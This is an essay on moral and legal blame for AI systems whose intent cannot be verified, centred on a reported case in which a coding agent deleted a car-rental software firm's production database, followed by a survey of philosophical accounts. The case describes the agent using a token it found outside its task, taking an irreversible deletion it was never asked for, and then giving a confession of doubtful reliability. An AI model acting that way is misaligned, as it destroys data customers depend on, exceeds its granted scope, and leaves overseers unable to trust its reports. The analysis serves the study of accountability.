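# Blame and responsibility for machines whose intent cannot be verified

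## Blame, responsibility and intent: the terms and the problem

In moral philosophy and law, blame and responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) concern who is at fault, and who has to pay, when an AI system causes harm. When a person causes harm, both fields usually start from what the person meant to do. A driver who aims at a pedestrian and a driver who skids on ice may cause the same injury, but people judge them differently. AI systems now write software, send messages and spend money with little supervision. Some of the harm they do looks deliberate, but nobody can yet establish, in a way an outsider could check, whether it is. Those who might be blamed or made to pay include the system itself, the developer that trains the underlying model, the deployer that puts the system into service and the user who gives it a task.

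### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands, for a routine task. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. The company's founder, Crane, described what followed in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

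The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a key to another company's service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, but it could also be used to delete stored data. The agent used it to send Railway a single command that erased the storage volume holding the live production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation.

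The backups seemed to vanish with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people turned up at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the command had made the backups look unavailable and that the company keeps further copies offsite. Railway then put a 48-hour delay on deletions through this interface, matching the one already in its dashboard.

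Crane had also asked the agent why it did it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had not been asked to delete anything. Crane presented this reply as a written confession. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, disagrees because the rules were in the text the model was processing, so it could recite them whether or not they had played any part in the deletion. The site adds that, with the right prompt, the model would confess to killing John F. Kennedy. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that AI agents can also be sycophantic toward the people they deal with. The reply may still be true, but the model would probably have produced much the same text either way, so the reply is nearly worthless as evidence of why the deletion happened.

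Nothing suggests that any human at the four companies meant to destroy the database. PocketOS had configured the agent with explicit safety rules, but the rule the agent quoted at most length forbids destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. The command the agent used only deletes a volume, so if the agent had any aim, it included deleting a volume but did not necessarily include destroying the rental firms' records.

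Some parties knew more than others. Crane writes that he did not know the token could delete volumes. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and it knew that deletions took effect immediately through one route and after 48 hours through another. According to Crane, a member of Anysphere's Cursor team had acknowledged in December 2025 that the mode meant to restrict the agent to reading had a critical bug.

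Nearly everyone involved could have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup elsewhere. Railway could have extended its delay sooner, and Anysphere could have made its product stop and ask. Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the sign-up steps made the broadest the easiest to create. The writer at The Daily WTF went through those steps and found that even the narrowest token can do anything within one environment. A token that could change PocketOS's production domains could therefore also have deleted its production volume.

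Each side attributed the cause to someone else. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). When critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (quoted in Information Age).

### Blame, responsibility and liability

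Saying that the agent is to blame may simply mean that it caused the loss, as a cat is to blame for a broken vase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes this causal sense from interpersonal blame, which responds to a moral agent's wrong or objectionable acts, attitudes or character. The hard questions about machines concern interpersonal blame, a judgment or reaction that holds an actor at fault for a wrong.

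Philosophers disagree about what such blame consists of. Cognitive accounts treat it as a judgment, such as that someone has shown ill will. Emotional accounts treat it as a feeling, such as resentment or indignation. Conative accounts include desires and intentions. For T. M. Scanlon, to blame people is to judge that they have impaired a relationship and to revise one's attitudes toward them in response. Functional accounts define blame by its function, often protest. Crane's post contains something of each, directed almost entirely at companies. He is "appalled" by Railway's response, tells readers they may want to reconsider using Railway, and protests against a whole industry. He shows the agent little of this, although it was the agent he asked for an explanation. Days later he told ABC News that he would go on using AI every day.

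Responsibility is a wider notion than blame. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that it has three distinct senses:

- **Attributability:** the act expresses the actor's own attitudes. The deletion would be attributable to the agent if it came from a settled disposition to push past obstacles, and would not be if it was a stray output.
- **Answerability:** others can ask the actor for its reasons. Crane put the question to the agent, and Railway answered for its own part in a long blog post.
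- **Accountability:** others may sanction the actor. Crane contacted lawyers, who can pursue a company and cannot pursue a model.

Smith (2012) contests this division in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holding that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. One of Shoemaker's examples is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He argues that her care reflects who she is, but that she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith answers that she does have reasons, in the history she and her son share. For Smith, what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. If she is right, Crane's question to the agent matters a great deal. On her view, a demand for justification makes sense only where the act reflects the actor's own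 evaluation of reasons, and a fluent reply from the agent does not show that its act did.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or repair it, and it may or may not rest on fault. If a court ordered PocketOS to compensate a rental firm for its lost Saturday, PocketOS would be liable, but nobody there would necessarily deserve blame. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the converse problem, in which blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for deserving it. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of that debate, treats such a gap as a lack of moral responsibility rather than legal liability, so a rule about who pays would not by itself close it.

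### The four grades of mens rea

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, or mens rea, as well as a harmful act. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US states, divides this mental state into four levels. The table gives the Code's test for each level when a crime involves causing a result, and illustrates each with a variation on the PocketOS facts.

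| Grade | Test | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the actor's conscious object | An employee tells the agent to wipe the production database in order to ruin the company |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware that the result is practically certain | An engineer deletes the volume to save storage fees, aware that the bookings will go too |
| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A manager knows the token can delete live data and leaves it where the agent can read it |
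| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk but is not | A manager leaves the token there and never finds out what it can do |

On Crane's account, PocketOS belongs in the bottom row at most, and perhaps in no row at all. The Code defines negligence as a gross deviation from reasonable care, while civil negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care. When a statute specifies no grade, the Code requires at least recklessness. It also defines "intentionally" as purposely, though in other parts of the law intent often includes knowledge.

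Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require the actor to have been conscious or aware of something. Negligence instead applies an objective standard, what a reasonable person would have noticed, although the Code also takes account of the circumstances the actor knew. A prosecutor can therefore prove negligence against someone who had no relevant thoughts at all, which makes it the easiest of the four to use when it is hard to tell what the actor was thinking.

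### What intent does in law

Intent also matters outside criminal law. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay sort its uses by function. In contract law, intent determines whether an act has legal effect. Their example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who had signed a paper selling his farm insisted that he was joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. US statutes on electronic transactions go further and recognise contracts that software concludes without a human watching, because the decision to deploy the software counts as the intent. Railway had built its interface on a similar principle, treating a valid token as a sufficient sign that the account holder wanted the deletion. The Daily WTF defends this as normal practice among cloud providers.

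In criminal law, intent determines how much blame is due. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the theft of government property requires criminal intent. Courts ordinarily infer intent from the circumstances, and sometimes they impute it, as when they treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

Intent also matters because someone who harms another intentionally faces broader liability, fewer defences and possibly punitive damages. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the defendant knew with substantial certainty that harm would follow, even if the defendant did not wish to cause it. If Railway had known with that certainty that agents would wipe a customer's volume, it would be in a far worse position than a company that was merely careless.

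Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, not a report on anyone's inner states, and that the law can apply it to an AI system's conduct wherever that serves the law's purposes. This is persuasive for contract but less so for crime. The Code's phrase "conscious object" names a state of mind, and conduct is the evidence for it. Jurors can infer that state of mind in a human being because they know from their own experience what usually lies behind such conduct. Nobody has that familiarity with a language model. What happened in the nine seconds at Railway would look the same whether the agent represented the deletion as a means to finishing its task or produced a command that tends to follow such error messages in its training data.

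### Three claims about a system's intent

People who discuss such cases often confuse three claims: that the system has no intent, that it has intent nobody can verify, and that it has intent that belongs to no legal person. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided" deletion was a reasonable step, then immediately calls it a next-word predictor doing what next-word predictors do.

If the system has no intent, evidence about its inner workings won't help to find the culprit, and the remedy is to judge the people around it. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay quote, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions and say the law can either ascribe an intent or hold actors to a standard of reasonable behaviour. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports similar remarks by Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission,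 an agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Ferguson said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", and that when companies had claimed a system escaped their control, the audit trails showed it doing what it had been told. His remark about audit trails fits the PocketOS case badly, since nobody told the agent to delete anything. The case is more consistent with judging the people around the system, because the agent, as Brinsa points out, never exceeded the access that the token gave it, and people had provided that access.

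If a system has an intent that nobody can verify, the remedy is better evidence. A full record of what the model wrote and ran before the deletion would be better evidence than a statement it produced afterwards, and so would reruns of the same situation with one fact changed. If the agent still sends the command when the volume is labeled as holding live customer data, a wrong guess about staging does not fully explain its behavior. Until such evidence exists, the burden of proof decides the case, because whoever has to prove the system's intent will lose. This is a reason to look for rules that do not require proof of intent.

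The remaining claim concerns legal status. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" as any natural person and, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. It does not list software. Even if investigators could read the agent's aims perfectly, they would still have no one to charge. The law could remedy this by attributing the system's intent to somebody who can stand trial or pay, as it already does with employers and their employees, or by making the system a person by statute. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017. Gervais and Nay reject it and favour attribution, arguing that conduct can matter in law even if its source has no legal standing.

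Solving one of these problems may not solve another. Better logs, for example, do not give a court anyone to hold liable. A rule that attributes a system's intent to a company has no effect if the system has no intent. If the intent exists but is hidden, the rule makes the company answerable for its agent's deliberate wrongs, but the company still wins when no one can show that the wrong was deliberate.

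### Four questions for any concept of blame

Any concept of blame or liability for such systems should be judged by four questions. First, does it fit what people know about the actor? Resentment at ill will is misplaced if its target has no will. Second, can anyone prove that its conditions hold? No one can currently prove the agent's "conscious object", but the token's powers and the missing delay are documented. Third, does it reward care and oversight, meaning the testing, monitoring, logging, investigating and reporting by which people learn what a system does and correct it? A rule that excuses a company whenever it can call its agent rogue gives the company a reason to know as little as possible. Fourth, does it compensate the victim? An AI agent owns nothing, and its apology would not cover a rental firm's losses from a Saturday without its bookings.

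## Philosophical arguments on whether a machine can be blamed

Philosophers who ask whether a machine can be blamed usually start with the conditions a person must meet to be blameworthy. They disagree about those conditions, and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database comes closer to meeting some versions than others. A separate line of argument concerns whether blaming a machine would do any good, regardless of whether it meets the conditions.

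### Ill will and responsiveness to reasons

Much of the modern debate goes back to P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observed that people respond to the attitude behind an injury as well as to the injury itself. Treading on someone's hand by accident may cause as much pain as doing it out of contempt, but the contempt provokes a resentment that the accident does not. He called resentment, indignation, gratitude and similar feelings "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another.

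Resentment can be out of place for two reasons. The act may not have shown ill will, as when someone steps on another person's hand because they slipped or did not know it was there. Or the person may be incapable of ordinary adult relationships, like a small child or someone with severe delusions. Others take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward such people. They manage, treat, train or guard against them, and may fear or pity them, but do not resent them. On this account, blame requires a target capable of ordinary adult relationships and an act that showed ill will or indifference.

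The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This would be a poor excuse from an engineer, because deleting a volume without checking shows some indifference to whoever depends on the data. It is doubtful that the agent had any concern for them that could have been stronger. It can discuss obligations far more fluently than a small child, but nobody has shown that a rental firm's bookings matter to it at all. On Strawson's account, the agent is therefore exempt from blame, at least provisionally, and the appropriate attitude is the one engineers already take toward faulty software.

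Many later philosophers keep the requirement of ill will but put less weight on relationships. They hold "quality-of-will" views, on which people deserve blame for acts that show too little regard for others. An AI system that gives more weight to finishing its task than to customers' records might seem to deserve blame on these views. If regard is just a pattern of giving weight to other people's interests, a machine can have too little of it, but if regard involves caring in a sense that includes feeling, a machine that feels nothing cannot be disrespectful.

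In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility depends on control. A person is responsible for an act, in their view, if it came from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that is responsive to reasons and is the person's own. A mechanism is responsive if someone using it would recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and would in at least some circumstances act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. People make the mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets of other people's reactions.

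An investigator can test part of this without settling whether the agent feels anything. If the agent stops when warned that the deletion will break its own task, but continues when warned that customers will be stranded, it responds to reasons but perhaps not to moral ones. Language models do refuse some harmful requests on stated moral grounds, so a coding agent may well meet part of the requirement. Ownership is more doubtful, because Fischer and Ravizza require people to form this view of themselves from appropriate evidence, which is meant to exclude people in whom a manipulator has implanted it. Training a model to write apologies is close to that kind of implanting.

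### Accountable without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that a machine can be a source of good or evil without being responsible for it. Their approach, which they call "mind-less morality", avoids the question of mental states.

Their method depends on what they call a level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer has chosen to look at. An owner, a mechanic and an insurer examining the same car will record different things and describe it differently, and all of them may be right. At a given level, something is an agent if it has three properties:

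- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

One of their examples is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961 and built from matchboxes. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position and contains coloured beads for the legal moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, removes the beads for the moves played if the machine loses, and adds more of them if it wins. Menace is an agent at the level of someone who watches only a series of games and sees a player that learns, but not at the level of someone who also watches the beads and sees a fixed procedure for updating the contents of boxes.

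Similarly, a customer sees a coding agent change its approach when a credential fails, while an engineer who could see every parameter of the model and all the text it processed would see the same fixed calculation repeated.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, that monitor hospital patients and adjust their behavior based on experience. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but an observer at the chosen level of abstraction cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders judge such agents by a threshold defined over their observable features, with a tolerance that people set. An email filter, for example, might count as good as long as it misclassifies no more than a fixed percentage of messages.

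Floridi and Sanders call an agent "accountable" for the good or evil of which it is the source. This is much weaker than accountability in Shoemaker's sense, in which others may sanction the actor. For Floridi and Sanders, responsibility also requires the right intentional states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death but was not responsible for it, because he had tried to avoid killing him. Similarly, a search-and-rescue dog is the source of a good when it saves lives, but it is not responsible for that good, because it treats the search as a game. Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. They recommend instead that people monitor and modify a harmful one, disconnect it from the network or, in the worst case, delete it without a backup.

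A great advantage of this approach is that outsiders can check all its conditions. However, it gives up on blame, and its results depend heavily on who chooses the level of abstraction. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, distinguishes the user's view from the designer's. According to the reply, if a fixed table controls the agent and the agent cannot alter it, the designer can see that the agent is not a moral agent and bears full responsibility for its behavior. Designers keep a strong responsibility, it argues, even for agents that can rewrite their tables. Relying on the user's view also creates a problem because Floridi and Sanders treat it as the appropriate view where users have no access to the code. A company could therefore make its product look more like an agent by keeping the code secret.

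In *Beyond the Responsibility Gap* (*Topoi*, 2025), Hyungrae Noh builds on Floridi's work and accepts that AI systems lack the conscious understanding and intention that traditional accounts of responsibility require. Noh proposes that developers, users and sufficiently autonomous systems share responsibility, meaning a duty to correct harm and prevent it from recurring, even if nobody foresaw it. People could then no longer excuse themselves by saying the harm was unforeseeable. The system's share is harder to make sense of, because a duty to stop and report an error is, in practice, a feature that a developer has to build. If that feature is missing, the developer is the one who should explain why.

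### The argument from corporations

People already blame companies and governments, which have no feelings of their own. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues from this practice that an AI system could in principle be responsible too.

List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, states that set goals, and the ability to act on both. He thinks firms and countries qualify because social scientists cannot explain their behavior well without ascribing goals to them. He argues that if the best explanation of something's behavior requires ascribing goals to it, people are provisionally justified in believing it has those goals. He applies the same definition to advanced AI systems, and describes a corporation as something like an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

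Intentional agency is not enough for responsibility, since many animals have it. List adds that a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgments about its options and act on them, have access to the information those judgments need, and control which option it takes. A well-organised company can do all this through its board and procedures. The conditions do not include having a body or feelings, so List sees no obstacle in principle to an AI system meeting them.

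One objection is that people build and run these systems, so any responsibility must be theirs. List replies that parents also do much to shape their children, but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. He holds people responsible for an AI system's conduct to the extent that they operated, authorised or designed the system, but argues that their responsibility may add up to less than people would assign to a human who had done the same thing. He compares this to the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the legal proceedings did not assign what seemed like enough responsibility for the disaster. List thinks the company itself should have borne the rest.

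The PocketOS agent appears to do well on List's conditions. It could state the rules it had broken, and it could have looked up what the command did or stopped to ask. But nobody knows whether the judgments it can write out influence what it does. A company's minutes and emails often show whether a warning reached the people who made a decision, but investigators have no comparably trustworthy record for a language model.

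Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that collectives can be responsible but denies that machines can, because designing a machine resembles covertly manipulating a person. The argument is strongest for a system whose designer chose each of its goals. In the standard examples of manipulation, the manipulator wants the victim to do a particular thing and arranges for it to happen. No one at Anthropic or Anysphere arranged for the deletion, so the analogy supports exempting the agent from blame more clearly than it supports blaming the designer.

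A more practical difference is that a corporation contains people. When customers blame a ferry company, someone there can read the complaint, feel ashamed and change the procedures. List acknowledges that AI systems merely have human designers and operators, but thinks this can make them even more independent than corporations. He suggests backing an AI system's responsibility with assets or insurance, which would compensate victims but would not provide anyone who understands the complaint.

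List also recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them moral agents or if some other party has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given technical difficulties and other ways of checking a system's quality. Hidden intent makes this requirement even harder to apply, because a regulator would have to certify that a system really acts on its moral judgments, which a liability agreement does not require.

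### What blaming a machine would achieve

Blaming an AI system might be useful even if no AI system deserves blame. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) examine the functions that philosophers have attributed to blame and ask which ones it can still serve when its target is a machine. They assume that the system has goals and representations in List's minimal sense, but not that it is conscious.

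Blaming a machine probably cannot serve as retribution. Blame has to harm wrongdoers to give them what they deserve, and Altehenger and Menges doubt that it can harm a system that has no painful experiences and probably no desire to avoid criticism. They do not regard this as much of a loss, because they reject the idea that harming the guilty is good in itself.

Blame can also change future behavior. A human supervisor could review complaints and adjust the system, or the system could learn from them directly. Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle to this in principle, and note that a well-programmed machine would not respond by blaming someone else. But complaints can change behavior without expressing blame. A calm bug report gives an engineer at least as much information as an angry one, and usually more. Crane's post about PocketOS did not retrain the model, but people at Railway afterwards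 introduced a 48-hour delay.

Another function of blame is to start a conversation. Blaming a friend for a cruel joke gives the friend a chance to explain or apologise. Altehenger and Menges think current systems, including chatbots, cannot take part in such an exchange because they cannot explain how they reached their decisions. The PocketOS agent offered an explanation, but an explanation nobody can check is of little help. People can still discuss the wrong with one another, as they discuss the crimes of long-dead slaveholders, and this can sharpen their moral judgment even though it cannot reach the wrongdoer.

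Blame can also serve as protest and as a signal to others. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who condemn the car make clear that their safety matters and show others which norms they accept, whether or not the car understands them.

Finally, blame helps people manage relationships. Drawing on Scanlon's account of blame, Altehenger and Menges replace Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, with an AI system that draws up the staff plans. If the system starts to neglect the plans to search the internet for bargains, its users will stop relying on it and perhaps order a new system. This response is sensible, but it is less clear that it is blame, since people also stop relying on a car that will not start.

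Altehenger and Menges conclude only that there is some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. A critic can accept every benefit they list and still deny that blame is fitting. If a tyrant will shoot everyone who does not admire him, his subjects have an excellent reason to admire him, but that does not make him admirable. Similarly, the benefits of resenting a machine are not evidence that it bears anyone ill will. Altehenger and Menges anticipate part of this objection. They reply that people avoid blaming those who do not deserve it mainly because doing so is unfair and hurts them, so the objection loses its force if blame cannot hurt a machine. This reply addresses unfairness, but resenting a machine that has no ill will would still misjudge the machine.

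Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, is much less enthusiastic about blame, even among humans. In her view, we hold people responsible mainly to encourage responsible behavior and to get wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done. She cites evidence that blame can defeat these aims, for example by making it harder for people with addictions to change. It can also teach people to avoid censure rather than harm.

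One of her examples, taken from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is Toyota. In its early years the company punished assembly-line workers for mistakes, so workers hid their mistakes, and small faults became large ones. Toyota later began to treat a reported fault as useful information about the whole process, and its quality improved greatly. Waller reports a similar improvement in air traffic control. Neither success story is a controlled comparison, and Toyota changed other things at the same time, including how much it valued workers' own ideas. Both are still relevant to AI, because correcting AI systems depends on people reporting what went wrong.

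Gogoshin would put most of the effort in before deployment. She wants everyone with a legitimate stake in a system to endorse it first, knowing what it does and how often it fails, and agreeing that its role is necessary and in the public interest. Her proposal requires no assumptions about the machine's mind, but it does depend on developers being candid. A developer with a product to sell has reasons to hide its failures that an assembly-line worker does not, and would still have those reasons if blame were removed.

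### Empty punishment and the shielded maker

Many philosophers find punishing a machine absurd. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Kenneth Himma argues that praise, censure and punishment make sense only for conscious beings. A fine or a reprimand works as a punishment because it is unpleasant, and nothing is unpleasant to something without experiences. A related argument is that someone who has never felt pain may know that hitting people is forbidden but does not fully grasp what is wrong with it, so a machine that has never felt anything could at most follow the rule.

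The argument about punishment is strong if these systems feel nothing, and Altehenger and Menges largely accept it. The argument about understanding is weaker because it seems to excuse corporations too. A defender of corporate blame can reply that a company, unlike an AI system, has employees who have felt pain and can supply the understanding.

Neither argument prevents people from correcting, retraining or withdrawing a system. People build embankments to prevent floods even though, as Floridi and Sanders point out, a river does not deserve them. Some philosophers would treat human offenders similarly. Gregg Caruso, whose work Gogoshin discusses, compares detaining dangerous people to quarantining carriers of a disease, who may have done nothing wrong. The danger justifies the detention, so it should be no harsher or longer than safety requires. If a coding agent deleted a volume, the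 same reasoning would justify taking away its power to delete volumes, even if the deletion was an innocent mistake, but would not justify deleting the model out of anger.

The other common objection is that blaming the machine protects its maker. Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that people who treat AI as a moral agent forget that companies with their own interests built it, which makes it easier for those companies to avoid responsibility. Railway's chief executive, for example, attributed the PocketOS deletion to a "rogue customer AI".

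Altehenger and Menges agree that blaming a machine risks shielding the company behind it. They say this danger may outweigh the reasons for blaming the machine, in which case people should blame only the company. But they add that sometimes no human is at fault, so blaming the machine shields nobody. Sometimes, too, a victim needs support when the real culprit is not there to confront. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, other diners may want to object before finding out who trained it.

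In principle, people could blame an AI system without blaming its developer any less, just as someone who hires a killer is no less guilty because the killer is guilty too. But a company can use its lawyers and press office to exploit any doubt about who is at fault, and the machine cannot contradict it. This seems a good reason to examine the conduct of the people involved first, even for someone who thinks that machines can deserve blame.

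### Blaming on probability

Nobody can currently verify what an AI system intends, which is a problem for all these accounts. People are rarely certain of one another's intentions either, so blame must be compatible with some uncertainty. The question is whether a mere probability of ill will is enough for blame.

Lara Buchak argues in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014) that a high probability of guilt is not enough to justify blame. She imagines that a phone is stolen from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. Nothing else points to either of them, but men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The owner should think Jake is very probably the thief, but it would be wrong to blame him on that basis. Blame seems to require a belief, based on evidence about Jake himself, that he did it, and a high probability drawn from statistics about men is not enough for such a belief.

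An observer can doubt both whether an AI agent has attitudes of the relevant kind and whether, if it does, the deletion expressed them. The owner of the phone at least knows that Jake is capable of theft. The observer might think there is a 30 percent chance that the agent has such attitudes and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that the deletion showed indifference to the customers. The chance that resentment is appropriate would then be only 15 percent. Resenting the agent slightly does not solve the problem, because even slight resentment is misplaced if the agent has no attitudes, and it may be too little if the agent was indifferent to the customers.

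Some defenders of blaming machines might answer that mistaken blame does Jake an injustice but does nothing to a program. That would make the mistake less serious, but the blame would still rest on a guess. Mistaken blame can also affect the people around the program, who may escape criticism or lose a useful tool. Someone who suspects ill will can respond in ways that require less evidence than blame does, such as demanding the logs, rerunning the situation or restricting the agent's access in the meantime. A modest probability of serious harm justifies a precaution, whether or not the harm would be deliberate.

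Requiring payment can be justified with much less certainty than blaming someone. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, whereas criminal courts, which also condemn, require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Payment can also be divided among several parties. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff sued over a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. She could not show which company had made the pills her mother took, so the Supreme Court of California allowed her to recover from several manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. This arrangement made sense even if none of them had made those pills. A company that pays by mistake can also get its money back, while an apology may not restore the reputation of someone wrongly accused.

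People can withhold blame indefinitely if an agent's intent is unclear, but someone is already bearing the loss. If no court orders a company to pay PocketOS's customers for the lost Saturday, these rental firms will bear the cost themselves, although they neither chose the agent nor gave it access to anything.

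## Philosophical arguments on whether its makers and users can be blamed

If the agent that deleted PocketOS's database can't fittingly be blamed, the obvious alternative is to blame its makers and users. As far as anyone knows, none of them ordered or predicted the deletion, and philosophers have argued for two decades over whether people deserve blame for what a machine does in such cases.

### The responsibility gap

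Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with how people normally divide responsibility for a machine between its manufacturer and its user. An operating manual, written or implied, describes what the machine will do and so gives the user control over it. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users have no reason to expect that.

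Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to traffic. One day an executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering would not have removed every such error, because a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some.

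The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can neither predict nor control some of its particular acts.
3. They therefore do not deserve blame for those acts.
4. The machine is not a fit target of blame either.
5. So nobody deserves blame for those acts, even when blame seems called for.

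Matthias focuses on whether makers and users can be blamed and says little about blaming the machine. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

A coding agent differs from the lift because its model's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in service. But Matthias makes a similar point about neural networks in general. Their knowledge is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so engineers have to infer it by testing, and no set of tests covers every situation users will create.

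In one footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers. In another, he considers a manufacturer who knows that 97 percent of its lifts perform within one percent of the optimum. He replies that this does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help settle who is responsible when one occurs.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

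Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and there was no targeting error or confusion about orders. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

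Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the officer who sent the weapon, or the weapon itself could be blamed. He thinks the programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. Even if they gave no warning, a weapon that learns may make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. The officer did not control the weapon's choice of target. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

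He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to deserve punishment. In his view, a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and an army that ignores this treats its enemies like vermin. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

The case against blaming the officer depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow concedes that if it only means "unpredictable", the officer is like someone who fires long-range artillery, and is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The officer is excused only if the weapon chooses its own targets, for ends of its own. Nobody can currently show that a coding agent has such ends, so the comparison with artillery fits the PocketOS deletion better than the comparison with child soldiers. A company that wanted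 to use Sparrow's argument to escape blame would have to prove that its product has ends of its own, which no outsider can verify.

### The wish to punish

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) focuses on what happens when people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, more than on who is responsible. People who suffer harm look for a culprit. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but they lack the mental capacities that punishment presupposes, and their makers will often have done nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher holds that deserving punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and that ordinary carelessness is not enough.

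Danaher accepts the objection that if nobody deserves punishment, no guilty person is escaping it, so even a firm believer in retribution has nothing to regret. He worries about how people will react when they want to punish someone and cannot. They may find a scapegoat, or lose faith in courts that cannot give them a culprit. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who would like criminal justice to be less concerned with retribution.

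### Blame for releasing the machine

The developer of an AI agent may know far more than the lift manufacturer seems to. Suppose its tests show the agent running a destructive command that nobody asked for in one of every 10,000 tasks. The developer releases the agent anyway, and customers give it 50,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such command is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or more than 99 percent. The developer foresaw misbehavior in general but could not have predicted which customer would suffer, when or how.

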